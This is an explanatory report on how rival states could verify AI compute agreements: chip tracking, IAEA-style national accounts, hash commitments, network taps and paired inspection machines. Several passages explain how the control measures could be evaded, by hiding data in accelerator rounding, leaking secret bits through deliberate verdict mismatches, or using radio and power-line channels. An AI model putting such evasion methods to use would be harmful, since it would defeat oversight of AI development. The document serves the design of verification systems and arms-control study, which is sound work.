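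American policy has moved towards such checks since 2025. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

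On 30 November 2026, during a scandal over suspected smuggling of its chips to China, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act, then before Congress, had support from both parties.

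None of this is evidence that the H20 had a hidden function in 2025. Nvidia has publicly announced Fleet Intelligence, and the bill would not require remote shutdown. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements as proof of location, but that Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. Chinese officials who worried about remote shutdown in 2025 therefore have more reason for concern now.

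### An American machine in a Chinese room

Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in letting one bloc build the security processor that governs another bloc's chips, because the builder could plant flaws and use them to restrict those chips.

The danger is smaller for a single machine that China doesn't depend on. If Washington switched off an American server testing a Chinese model, the test would stop but China would lose little. China's main worry would be that the server might send out the model's weights. Because China controls the building, it can prevent this with the same kind of shielded room that would protect a foreign host's questions. The inspectors would bring and guard the server, and they would have more reason to trust the score because the processor came from an American vendor.

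This reverses the two sides' positions in the test abroad. The host can keep data from leaving its own building no matter who made the chips. The visitor can't, so it has a greater need for a vendor it trusts. A commercial service such as the Shanghai hospital's would be harder to isolate because it has to stay connected to its users, but the hospital could still put the server behind its own equipment that passed only prompts and answers.

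Trade policy could hinder either arrangement. An American developer that wanted to use Nvidia's advanced accelerators in China would probably need an export licence, and the Chinese authorities would have to allow their import. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Nvidia was selling only small numbers of its H200 accelerator to China in November, although Washington had allowed the sales since December 2025, and that Beijing had been slow to approve purchases by Chinese companies.

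## A government policing its own companies and signing declarations to other states

A treaty on AI could leave much of the policing to the governments that sign it. Suppose China promises that no Chinese company will train a model above an agreed size without a licence, and the Chinese regulator requires every large data centre to send it attestation reports. The regulator is the relying party, and a company that wants to train an unlicensed model would gain from a false report. The government's power over Hygon, which made the reports nearly worthless to Washington, makes them more useful to the regulator, because officials can enter the factory, demand a record of every key that Hygon has certified, and prosecute anyone who sells a false certificate.

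Chinese regulators would probably prefer a Chinese vendor. If Chinese companies used American processors, the regulators would depend on American root keys to enforce Chinese law, and the H20 dispute showed how little Chinese officials trust American chips. The US is already moving towards relying on a domestic vendor too. When Nvidia makes foreign cloud providers use Fleet Intelligence, the US Commerce Department will rely on Nvidia's tool to catch companies that move chips where they shouldn't. Nvidia earns money from selling those chips, so the department has some reason to check Nvidia as well.

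A domestic vendor's attestations don't help a government if the vendor is also the company under suspicion. Huawei runs a cloud and holds the root key for the enclaves in it, so a regulator would want either another vendor's processors in Huawei's data centres or control over Huawei's signing keys. The regulator would also have to inspect the buildings, because physical attacks on enclaves are cheap. But a company that attacks its own chips risks losing its licence and having its managers imprisoned, which is a stronger deterrent than most states face.

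### How nuclear inspectors use national accounts

Nuclear safeguards divide the work in a similar way. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. According to the IAEA, the committee that designed these agreements in 1970 wanted international safeguards to build as far as possible on the work of a national organisation in each state. Iran's agreement with the IAEA, for instance, requires Iran to keep its own accounts of nuclear material and the agency to verify the findings of that accounting, partly with its own measurements.

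The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) compares these accounts to a bank's. A plant's operator divides the site into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and periodically counts the stock. The gap between the books and the count is the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

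Measurements are never exact, so this number is rarely zero. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the operator, the national authority and the agency each test whether measurement error could explain the gap.

A regulator could keep similar accounts of computing. Ten thousand accelerators provide 7.2 million accelerator-hours in 30 days. If a company's records show 6.6 million hours of licensed work and 0.5 million hours of idleness and repairs, then 100,000 hours, or 1.4%, are unaccounted for. Careless record-keeping might explain the gap, but so might a hidden run on 1% of the data centre's capacity, which Gloria Z worried about and which would need 72,000 hours a month.

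Under its agreements, the IAEA must make full use of the national accounts and avoid repeating the state's work. It may, for example, check a random sample of a national inspectorate's findings. It still has to reach its own conclusions, using its own seals and laboratories. Without national accounts, the IAEA would find it hard to manage safeguards on the scale reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

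Two regions add their own inspectors to the IAEA's. EU countries also accept safeguards from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, as Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) explains. Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, so the German government can't give orders to the people who inspect a German plant. Argentina and Brazil have a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites.

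ABACC is the closer precedent for the United States and China, because Argentina and Brazil had been rivals with secret enrichment programmes. But their presidents had toured each other's enrichment plants several years before the two countries founded the agency in 1991. Its value also comes from letting each side's inspectors into the other's plants. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, have never accepted the full IAEA system and allow inspections only at civilian sites they have offered.

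### What the national records leave out

If Chinese companies filed attestation reports with a Chinese regulator, foreign inspectors would get an ordered archive showing which program each data centre reported running, on which chips and when. They could check a random sample of entries by asking for the underlying data or visiting the sites. They could also look for oddities, such as a group of chips that reported every day for six months and then stopped. Since the regulator would have its own reasons to catch dishonest companies, inspectors could focus on whether the government was honest.

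The archive can't settle that, because a government that wanted a company to train a forbidden model could have the regulator leave the run out, or have Hygon sign a false report for it. Nuclear inspectors have also faced the problem of omissions. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 exposed the limits of an inspection system that had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities.

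After South Africa voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons, the IAEA had to establish that the country's declaration was complete as well as correct, and South Africa gave it access to any place at any time. An attestation archive could likewise be incomplete even if every entry in it were correct. Inspectors could check for omissions only by looking in places from which no report had ever been filed.

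### Fixing a declaration before anyone can check it

Even if Washington doesn't believe the archive, it can benefit from making China commit to its contents early. Each evening the regulator could put the day's reports in a file, add a secret random number, and send Washington a hash of the result. If r_t is the file for day t and s_t the random number, the fingerprint is

c_t = H(c_{t−1} ‖ r_t ‖ s_t).

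The random number prevents American analysts from working out what the file contains by hashing guesses until one matches. Each fingerprint also includes the previous one, so altering an old file would change every later fingerprint, and Washington already has those. Inspectors can later name a date and ask to see that day's file. If China gives them a revised version, its fingerprint won't match the one Washington has.

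Arms-control researchers have developed a similar scheme for warheads. In 2005 a US National Academies report suggested that states exchange hashed declarations of their stockpiles and reveal them gradually. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead. Every event, such as a move or an inspection, adds an entry to the warhead's chain, and the other side can challenge past entries. The design combines American and Russian hash functions so that neither country has to trust the other's standard. An agreement with China could use SM3, the Chinese standard, in the same way.

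The government should sign the fingerprints with its own key. If a report carried only a Hygon chip's signature, Beijing could claim that a thief had extracted the chip's key and forged the report, and the cheap attacks on American enclaves make this excuse believable. If Beijing had signed too, it could not deny having made the declaration. It could still say that a company had deceived it, so the treaty would have to make each state responsible for what its companies report.

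Suppose a file from March records that 2,000 accelerators in Guizhou spent the month training a licensed weather model. In November, an engineer defects with the real logs, satellite images show that the building had no working cooling in March, or inspectors repeat part of the declared computation and get a different result. The fingerprint prevents China from changing its account of March to fit the new evidence. China has to defend the original account or refuse to open the file, which would itself look suspicious.

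In 1992, for example, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Samples from the site pointed to several operations over several years, and American satellite photographs suggested that there were hidden waste stores. Because North Korea had already declared a single operation, it couldn't easily change its account.

A careful cheat would invent a consistent false history and commit to it. Perry argues that this is risky for warheads, because a government keeping both true and false records might lose track of real weapons, and foreign intelligence might notice inconsistencies. The first risk is much smaller for AI, since an error in a list of computing jobs wouldn't cause a government to lose track of a bomb. The second risk remains, but its size depends on how much foreign intelligence can see.

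### When the risk of exposure deters cheating

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) uses the term "covert adversary" for a party that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell think this describes behaviour in many business, political and diplomatic settings. Earlier work had mostly assumed either parties who follow the rules but snoop, or parties who will do anything. Protocols that protect against the second kind are inefficient. Aumann and Lindell obtained much more efficient protocols by allowing some cheating to succeed, provided that the honest side catches each attempt with at least a fixed probability ε, the deterrence factor.

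In one version of the protocol, one party prepares ten scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens nine to check them. If the first party tampers with one copy, it escapes detection about one time in ten. The same odds apply when inspectors take home nine of ten copies of a plutonium instrument.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the idea to AI agreements between rival states. As with the theft of a hosted model, the threat of exposure deters a cheater when its expected cost exceeds the gain. With C for the cost of exposure and G for the gain, the condition is

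ε·C > G.

This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain either way. Aumann and Lindell compare it to a bank robber who may keep the stolen money after an arrest. A state whose secret training run comes to light after it has finished is in that position, because it still has the model. If inspectors expose the run early enough to stop it, the state gains only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes

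ε·C > (1 − ε)·G.

The table shows how large the cost of exposure must be, as a multiple of the gain.

| Chance of exposure | Exposure after the model is finished | Exposure in time to stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Early exposure makes much more difference when exposure is likely than when it is unlikely. Under the model agreement for nuclear safeguards, the objective is "timely detection" and the deterrent is the risk of early detection. A defector who comes forward eight months after a training run does not make detection timely.

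The argument is weaker for reports from the inspected state's own vendor, because nobody knows ε, the probability that cheating is caught. In Aumann and Lindell's protocols, ε can be derived mathematically. Signature checks can't catch a competent vendor, so any chance of exposure comes from defectors, satellites, and sampling of the data behind the reports. Cankaya notes that a cheater can also rehearse on a replica of the system and use only attacks that have worked reliably. But the cheater has to keep succeeding. If each day's forgery carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of exposure, the risk over a year would be 31%. The actual risk would probably be lower for the same daily odds, because the days wouldn't be independent. A method that fooled inspectors in March would probably fool them in April.

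The consequences of exposure are also uncertain. Cankaya points out that a hash may fail to match because of a software fault or a cosmic ray, and a cheater can use these as excuses. The two sides would need to agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that ends by determining whether the mismatch was an error or malicious.

*Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's model so that the honest party gets a certificate of the cheating that will persuade outsiders and that nobody can forge to frame the innocent. The paper argues that even a small chance of detection would then be enough to deter cheating, because cheaters would fear public humiliation. A signed declaration provides part of such a certificate, because any third country can check Beijing's signature. The certificate also needs evidence that the declaration is false, which Beijing can dispute and Washington may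 not want to publish for fear of exposing its source.

Even when evidence of cheating is convincing, the consequences may be too weak to deter it. When the IAEA asked to inspect the suspected waste stores in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

### Whether the vendor's help adds witnesses

Forging an attestation report might be riskier than sending a false letter, because someone at the vendor has to help and might later talk. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance that at least one of n people reveals it is 1 − 0.995^(5n).

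| People who know | Chance of a leak within five years |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 50 | 71% |
| 55 | 75% |

If 50 engineers and data-centre staff already know about a hidden training run, five more people at the vendor raise the chance of a leak by only about four points. The extra five matter more if the hidden project is tiny. The 0.5% leak rate per person is a guess. A government could lower it by choosing reliable people, and could keep the number who know small, as Crypto AG's owners did.

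The forgery may need fewer than five people. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, requires at least three of seven appointed officers to be present before anyone can use its most important signing key. A vendor might have similar rules for its root key, but a forger could use a key lower in the chain. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to intercept Iranian users' traffic for weeks. A user in Iran exposed the interception by reporting a warning from Google's browser, which carried its own list of Google's genuine keys.

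An agreement could make forgery harder to hide by requiring the vendor to publish each chip's certificate at manufacture, in a log that allows additions but not deletions. Browser makers already expect website certificates to be logged this way. Inspectors could then question any certificate that appeared long after the rest of its batch, or compare the number of certificates with the number of chips in declared data centres. The log wouldn't expose a vendor that had kept copies of the keys in genuine chips.

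The vendor's managers might also refuse to take part in a forgery if exposure would ruin the company. Nvidia sells chips around the world and could lose customers in every other country if a forgery were proven. Hygon sells mainly in China, where many of its customers answer to the government that would have ordered the forgery.

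## Pairing each side's own processors so that neither has to trust the other's

In his design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya tries to avoid relying on the rival state's vendor. He would have each state treat every information-processing chip as untrusted unless its own country made and assembled it, even if its own inspectors have examined the chip. He also urges researchers to give low priority to work on processors that both rival states can trust. Each side would instead check the same evidence on its own processors, and a verdict would leave the building only if the results matched.

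The evidence comes from network taps, which copy the traffic on the cables into and out of a data centre. Computers in a guarded room in the same building later re-run a random sample of the recorded work. For example, suppose the data centre is in China, the United States is the inspecting state, and a customer in Shanghai sends a question to a model running in the data centre.

### Recording the request

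The question travels over a network link to a group of a few hundred accelerators, and the answer returns over the same link. An American tap on the link divides the traffic into groups of packets and hashes each group, without working out which packets belong to which customer. Cankaya wants the tap's circuits to be fixed and very simple, with no software to attack. Engineers could build them in a field-programmable gate array, a chip they configure after it leaves the factory, so a saboteur in the factory would have trouble knowing what to alter.

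The hashes travel to the United States over an optical fibre, and a splitter gives the Chinese operators a copy of the light. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, so both sides can inspect it with a microscope. The operators recompute the hashes from their own copy of the traffic and check that the tap sent nothing else. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the tap can therefore use a processor that only the inspecting state trusts.

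Even a tap that sent the right hashes could leak secrets through their timing or through slight changes in the light. To prevent this, Chinese equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and resends the hashes as new light, on its own schedule. Another splitter lets the Americans check that this equipment didn't alter the hashes. Both sides record when the hashes arrive, because a tap could hide data in the last digits of its own timestamps.

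The Chinese operators could also try to smuggle out the results of a forbidden job inside ordinary traffic. Internet packets contain some numbers that the sender can choose freely. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that overwrites them with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a cryptographic commitment to it. Once both commitments have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers, a and b, and the device uses

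r = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever the two strings of bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If either side chose at random, the other can't steer r. A side that had seen the other's number could still refuse to reveal its own, so the agreement would have to treat refusals as faults.

The Chinese side keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes cover which requests. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage and hashing needed for 100,000 accelerators answering customers at full speed, with each output token sent in its own message. The operators would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing roughly €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Outgoing traffic would be about 320 gigabits a second, which a chip costing about $4,000 could hash with 13% of its circuits.

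Each hash also has to cover enough text that American analysts can't work out the contents by hashing guesses until one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month, so they recommend at least ten tokens in each message.

Taps are easiest to install for services that answer customers, because each model needs only a small group of accelerators. Training uses far more chips at once, so taps would have to surround the whole cluster or cover its much faster internal links. That makes a cap on training harder to check with taps than a rule about how finished models are used.

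### Re-running the request

Months later, American inspectors choose some of the recorded hashes at random, and one of them covers the Shanghai question. The inspectors send their challenge into the guarded room over a one-way link, with a laser at the sending end and only a light detector at the other. The Chinese operators supply the matching traffic and whatever else is needed to repeat the computation there: the model's weights, the type of hardware, the software versions, how the work was divided among the chips and the number of requests the chips were handling together.

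An American machine and a Chinese machine in the room receive identical copies of all this. Each one goes through the same steps:

1. It hashes the supplied traffic and compares the result with the hash from the tap.
2. It reassembles the question and answer and checks them against the operators' list.
3. It runs the declared model on the question and compares the output with the recorded answer.
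4. It checks that the model is on the approved list and that the request had no forbidden purpose.

If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, China has failed the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the operators may have declared the wrong details, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the data centre may have done something other than the declared work.

When the machines reach the same verdict, they send it out through a link with splitters like those on the tap, so both governments see exactly what leaves. A clean verdict contains only the hashes that the inspectors asked about. A verdict of violation could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. If the verdicts differ, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate.

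Running a large model takes accelerators that are too complex for either side to vouch for. Cankaya would give each side its own small, simple processor, which would pass the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator. The accelerator receives the question but not the recorded answer, so it can't copy that answer. The Americans could use the same Chinese accelerators as the data centre. A rigged accelerator would fool them only if it could repeat whatever undeclared computation had produced the answer.

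Exact repetition is difficult because accelerators round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. Cankaya thinks each side can reproduce the rounding exactly if the operators record the conditions of the original run. If the comparison allows small differences instead, the operators can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operators could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. In a cluster of 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate assumes the cluster runs at full capacity and the operators control every answer.

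*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar design, in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware. Inspectors would measure how well a permitted computation predicts each token of output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for the results of undeclared work.

### What the Chinese machine contributes

The Chinese machine protects China. The American machine handles Chinese weights and customers' data in readable form, but it can't send out anything that the Chinese machine hasn't also produced, and it can't report a Chinese violation on its own. Chinese officials could also request an attestation report from a Hygon processor in the room, to check that nobody had changed the processor's software. They would have good reason to believe the report, because China would be the relying party.

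The United States relies only on its own machine. The table applies Cankaya's rule that nothing leaves the room until the machines agree. It assumes that a dishonest machine always gives the verdict its supplier wants, so a dishonest American machine always reports a violation and a dishonest Chinese machine never does.

| American machine | Chinese machine | Outcome if China complied | Outcome if China broke the rules |
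|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | "Complied" | "Violation" |
| Honest | Dishonest | "Complied" | No verdict |
| Dishonest | Honest | No verdict | "Violation" |
| Dishonest | Dishonest | No verdict | No verdict |

China can block a verdict it doesn't want, but it can't produce a favorable one by itself. A false verdict would require both machines to make the same error, which could happen if an attacker rigged both or if they shared a faulty component. Cankaya therefore wants them to come from separate supply chains and share as little code as possible.

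A third country can't tell from a missing verdict which machine was rigged. The United States knows whether it rigged its own, and if it didn't, it can conclude that China rigged the other one or that something broke. That is far more than it can learn from a report signed by Hygon, but it would have trouble proving it to anyone else.

### Adding a machine from a neutral supplier

Cankaya recommends at least three machines, with the third from a supplier that a third party trusts, and he would still require all of them to agree. Another rule, which he doesn't propose, would release any verdict that two of the three machines reached. The table compares the rules when one or more machines give the same false verdict.

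| Machines giving the false verdict | Two machines, both must agree | Three machines, all must agree | Three machines, two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True verdict | True verdict | True verdict |
| Chinese only | No verdict | No verdict | True verdict |
| American only | No verdict | No verdict | True verdict |
| Neutral only | True verdict (no neutral machine) | No verdict | True verdict |
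| Chinese and neutral | No verdict | No verdict | False verdict |
| American and neutral | No verdict | No verdict | False verdict |
| Chinese and American | False verdict | No verdict | False verdict |
| All three | False verdict | False verdict | False verdict |

If all three machines must agree, the neutral machine makes a false verdict harder to produce but adds one more machine that can block a true verdict. The neutral machine is most useful in a dispute, because investigators who see two machines agreeing against a third have a good idea which one to examine. They would need permission to learn which machine disagreed, and that information reveals slightly more than a missing verdict does.

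Majority voting would stop China from blocking a verdict alone. But it would let the neutral supplier decide every dispute between the two governments, which gives both a strong reason to bribe or threaten it. China would also object that the American and neutral machines could together release something the Chinese machine had rejected.

### Leaks through deliberate faults

Even if a verdict is released only when all the machines' results match, a rigged American machine can leak a little information through deliberate mismatches. Its designers could program it to give a wrong verdict whenever the next bit of some Chinese secret was a 1. The Chinese machine's verdict would differ, no verdict would come out, and American analysts would record a 1. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per deliberate fault. He proposes that the two states agree in advance on a fault budget, a rate of faults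 above which they will suspect sabotage.

The total leak can be considerably larger than the number of faults, because the choice of which check to spoil also carries information. If the inspectors run n checks a year and the budget allows up to k faults, the machine can leak at most

log₂[C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] bits a year,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i checks out of n.

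China could also exploit the budget by having its machine block the verdict whenever a check found a violation. The last column of the table shows the largest share of requests that could have broken the rules, at 95% confidence, if every blocked verdict hid a violation. The figures assume 3,000 random checks a year.

| Faults allowed in a year | Most that a dishonest American machine could leak | Largest share of violations that China could be hiding |
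|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0.10% |
| 1 | 12 bits | 0.16% |
| 5 | 51 bits | 0.35% |
| 10 | 94 bits | 0.57% |

If the machines never failed, allowing no faults would be best for both sides. But if ordinary breakdowns spoiled one check in a thousand, the inspectors would see three faults in an average year. Allowing five faults a year would then lead to a false alarm about once every twelve years, and allowing ten would almost never lead to one.

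A leak of 94 bits a year is tiny compared with the size of a model's weights. But it is serious if an encryption key ever passes through the room, because a typical key has 256 bits and the machine could leak all of it in less than three years. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter here. However, the room might need only three racks of equipment, so guards can watch it much more closely than a whole data centre. Cankaya's design doesn't specify what the two sides should do once faults exceed the budget, which he says is partly a political question.

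### Joining two countries' hash functions

The tap and the machines all compute hashes, and each state may suspect a hash function that the other state's standards body approved. In their proposal for warhead passports, Perry and Zhukov compute both countries' functions and join the results:

H(x) = SHA-256(x) ‖ GOST(x).

H(x) combines the outputs of SHA-256, the American function, and GOST R 34.11-94, the Russian one. To alter an old declaration without changing H(x), a cheater would have to find a substitute that matched the original under both functions. If American intelligence knew of a secret weakness in SHA-256, that alone wouldn't let Washington change its records undetected, because Russia would notice that the GOST half was different.

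Joining hashes slows the part of the proposal in which each state would also send a mathematical proof that every warhead update followed the treaty's rules, without revealing the update. Perry and Zhukov calculate that SHA-256 alone makes such proofs more than 200 times as complex as a hash function designed for the purpose would. With both hashes joined, producing one proof took nearly 33 minutes on a rented server, while checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. The 33-minute delay is tolerable for a warhead that moves occasionally, but not for every request to an AI model. The team behind the proposal showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

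The cost is much lower for a network tap because it only has to compute hashes. A $4,000 chip would probably have room for both SHA-256 and China's SM3.

Joining the functions protects records from alteration but doesn't make them more secret. If either function reveals something about the traffic, the joined hash reveals it too. Cryptographers have designed more elaborate combinations that can preserve several security properties at once.

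### What engineers had tested by 2026

Cankaya and colleagues had simulated their device in software but not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre. They think the gap can be closed, because other researchers had built a device that rewrote packets at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

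Work on exact repetition has gone further. Cankaya has written software that reproduces an accelerator's rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model, although he calls it an unoptimised proof of concept. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that makes its large V4 model give identical results on every run, reportedly with little loss of speed. DeepSeek released it for its own reasons, but it provides some of what American inspectors would need to check Chinese data centres.

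Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run early tests of memory wiping. Inspectors would fill an accelerator's memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at random moments. If the accelerator answered correctly and quickly enough, inspectors could conclude that it had no space left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a group of accelerators, and hours if the inspectors also wiped the disks.

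The weakest part is the wall around the data centre. The taps are useful only if data has no other way out, and operators could send it by radio or through the power supply. Cankaya thinks that inspectors can realistically hold such channels below a few kilobits a second but not close them entirely. At one kilobit a second, sending out a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, while a four-gigabyte model would take about one year. The limit would therefore stop someone from stealing or secretly exporting a large model, but not a small one or a short answer to an important question. Power-line filters good enough for this purpose exist, but manufacturers mostly assemble and test them by hand.

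Mathematical proofs of the kind that Perry and Zhukov use could eventually replace the guarded room, so that no American machine would handle Chinese data. In one published system, one accelerator needed 803 seconds to prove that it had processed 2,048 tokens correctly with a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya calculates that, at that rate, 100 of a data centre's 200,000 accelerators could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. But researchers haven't worked out how to include an accelerator's exact rounding in such a proof, and Cankaya treats proofs as a fallback until they do.

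### Building a machine that both sides trust

Other researchers think two rival states could verify a machine together. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre, together with a mutually verified data centre that can run computations on secret data. They conclude that states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

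Much of this agrees with Cankaya. His taps are narrow-purpose hardware, and he and his colleagues say they build directly on the Oxford report's idea of recording all the traffic that crosses a data centre's perimeter. The disagreement is mainly about the guarded room. In a mutually verified data centre, both sides would examine the hardware and code until they were willing to accept the machines' results. One verdict would then be enough, neither government could block it by rigging its own machine, and nobody could leak secrets by making the machines disagree.

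The best evidence against this comes partly from the same institute. In April 2026, Ilhan, Harack and two colleagues reviewed methods for verifying a chip's design and manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues report that the reviewers concluded no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, who could change a chip's dopants or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package. Harack and colleagues need a combination of methods to be enough, and this conclusion leaves that question open. Cankaya thinks that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

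Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would require both sides to trust many more devices. Under this proposal, every accelerator would have a small companion processor that both sides could audit, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The companion would check the accelerator's work against agreed rules, which the parties could update. The companion's design would be open source. In a 2025 paper on the technical options, Petrie and Aarne estimated that developers could have such hardware ready by 2027.

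A companion processor could detect a hidden job while it was running, or refuse to let it start, whereas a tap records only what crosses the boundary and could miss a job whose results never leave the building. But each companion would be a chip that at least one side hadn't made, and a flaw copied into a million of them would affect a million accelerators. Each side could supply its own companion for every accelerator, with both required to approve each job. Either government could then stop the other's accelerators, a possibility Chinese officials objected to in the H20 dispute.

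| | Each side's own machines | Mutually verified data centre | Companion processor on every accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Works with installed chips, and one side can't forge a verdict | One verdict that neither side can block | Can stop forbidden work before it starts |
| Cost | Cankaya's target is below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Major investment in new verification hardware | Extra hardware for every accelerator |
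| Time to deploy | Cankaya's target is weeks or months | A few years of serious effort | Development by 2027, then installation |
| Likely result of a hidden flaw in one design | A blocked verdict | A false verdict that nobody notices | A false verdict that nobody notices |

Cankaya's figures are targets that no one has met. At $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators cost $3 billion, so his ideal would allow $30 million for the taps, the room and the guards' equipment. His schedule assumes that suppliers can increase production quickly and that both governments let each other's equipment into the building. Negotiating that access could take longer than the engineering.

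A mutually verified data centre is the better arrangement if inspectors can find every important flaw in a chip, because it avoids stalemates and fault budgets. If they will miss some, paired machines are safer, because a flaw in one machine normally causes a disagreement instead of a false verdict. The two sides could also do both, by examining each other's machines as thoroughly as they can and then requiring the machines' results to match. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains would add protection, but don't want the system to depend on that transparency.
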